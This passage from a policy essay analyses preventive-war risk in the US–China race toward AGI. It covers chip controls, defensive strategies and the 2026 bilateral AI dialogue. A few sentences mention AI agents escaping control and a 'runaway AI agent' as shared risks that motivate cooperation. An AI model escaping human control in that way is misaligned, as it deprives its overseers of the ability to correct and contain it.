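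The original proposal partly anticipates these objections. Transparency would improve intelligence, and agreed escalation steps would make the danger point less vague. Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish an AI lead that leaves nuclear deterrence intact from a "strategic monopoly" that ends it, which suggests a possible threshold, though outsiders could not easily tell which was coming. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later answered their critics, and Patell and Guest quote them as claiming that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. This is a strong argument against relying on promises, but not against foreclosure guarantees, which do not depend on trust.

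*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gives some support to both sides. It models the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but both states choose sabotage. Repeating the game usually makes cooperation easier, but in Root's models it makes the competition worse, as do "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a preemptive strike. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds risks that both states share, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. On this reasoning, Hendrycks and colleagues may be right about what states will do, but agreements on shared dangers are the better way to escape the competition.

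### Chip controls and the speed of the race

American controls on advanced chips slow China's progress in AI. This reduces any risk that American leaders will attack because they fear China will overtake them. But it also widens the gap between the two countries, which increases any risk that Chinese leaders will attack because they fear permanent inferiority.

Export controls also impose a visible loss when they withdraw something China already uses. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. By Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a leader who loses something worth 10 needs a separate gain of about 25 to compensate. Refusing to sell a chip that China has never been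 able to buy should provoke less resentment than withdrawing one it already uses, for the same strategic effect.

The most worrying precedent is the American freeze of Japanese assets in July 1941, which gave Japan's leaders a deadline. The comparison is imperfect because China depends less on American chips than Japan did on American oil. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it is allowed to buy, because it was building its own supply. He thought Chinese chips were probably "many years behind", though he had an interest in defending American export policy.

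Sarah Kreps's suggestion that a faster and clearer race might be safer has problems under both accounts of decline. In the bargaining models, clarity helps only if it turns a decision for war into one for peace. Suppose war is worth 110 to a risk-neutral leader, while peace is worth 115 if his state's decline is mild and 100 if it is steep. If he doesn't know which decline his state faces, he fights when he puts the chance of steep decline above one in three. A leader who puts it at one in two will fight, and clear evidence would stop him half the time. But a leader who puts it at one in four will keep the peace, and clear evidence would lead him to war a quarter of the time.

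Clarity does not help the leader who measures losses from 200 and faces fixed offers, because he fights under either decline. Speed is worse for him because he has less time to accept the change, and it also leaves a calculating rival less time to extract concessions while it is still strong. Kreps's argument is more convincing where leaders suspect a secret programme that does not exist, as they did in Iraq.

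### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States aim to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes. They reject the idea that it must either win the race or restrict its pace. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disable and develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, so that a rival would gain less from attacking or from reaching AGI first.

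Trying to win the AI race gives a lagging rival a reason to act before it loses. Restricting progress would address that fear, but each state would have to trust or verify the other's restraint. The Rideout strategy avoids this problem because a state can protect itself without anyone's agreement. But protection takes years, and a rival that expects its targets to become much harder to hit has a reason to strike first, as Israel did before the reactors in Iraq and Syria started up. The United States therefore gains most by starting this protection before rivals feel threatened.

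Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" also depends on dispersing, hardening and defending AI infrastructure. He adds formal commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress, better intelligence, and enough investment to keep the United States from falling decisively behind. He admits that the two countries don't trust each other enough for promises alone to work.

He expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, with no single moment when one state can impose its will. Loss aversion supports this optimism because gradual change gives states time to adjust. Commitment models support it only if the total shift is small, because patient states may fight over a large shift even when each step is small.

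### The US–China dialogue in December 2026

According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China and the US held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade talks. After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Greek site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information the governments would share.

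Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). He had also suggested discussing AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. In Root's model, shared risks like these make cooperation possible.

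According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi more generally as wanting AI to remain "under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

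Taiwan's United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reported that the next round of US-China AI talks would take place on 27 November, but neither government appears to have published an account of it by early December. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce was due to run until 10 January 2027 (VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026)).

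The dialogue mainly addresses accidents and misperception. An incident channel could keep a government from mistaking a rival's runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. It would do little about a commitment problem, since neither government has publicly offered to limit or open up its leading AI projects. Bessent said on his return from Shenzhen that American laboratories must keep their lead, and Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The published descriptions of the talks include no pledge against sabotaging each other's AI programmes, such as the one Mazarr recommends.

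### Measures that help under every theory

Protecting AI infrastructure works against all three causes of an attack. In the survival example, leaders hold back if an attack has less than about a 0.25 chance of ending the danger. Suppose dispersal and hardening cut the actual chance from 0.5 to 0.1. A leader who overestimated it by 0.1 would put it at 0.2 and still hold back. His attitude to losses would not matter, because only survival counts in this example.

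Secure nuclear forces also help because they reassure a lagging state and leave a leading state with less to gain from attacking to preserve its AI monopoly. China could strengthen its own forces without American consent, and Washington could help by not treating that buildup as preparation for an attack.

Concessions also work under every theory if they are large enough and arrive at once. In the earlier mild-decline comparison, the accurate, risk-neutral leader needed a peace worth 110, and the overconfident leader who measured losses from 200 needed 127. A rival that does not know which leader it faces can satisfy both by offering 127, which is 17 more than calculation alone requires. For AI, the concession could be continued access to chips and services that the lagging state already uses, with controls limited to newer products. An offer of 127 would still not satisfy a leader who believed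 that his state needed 150 to survive.
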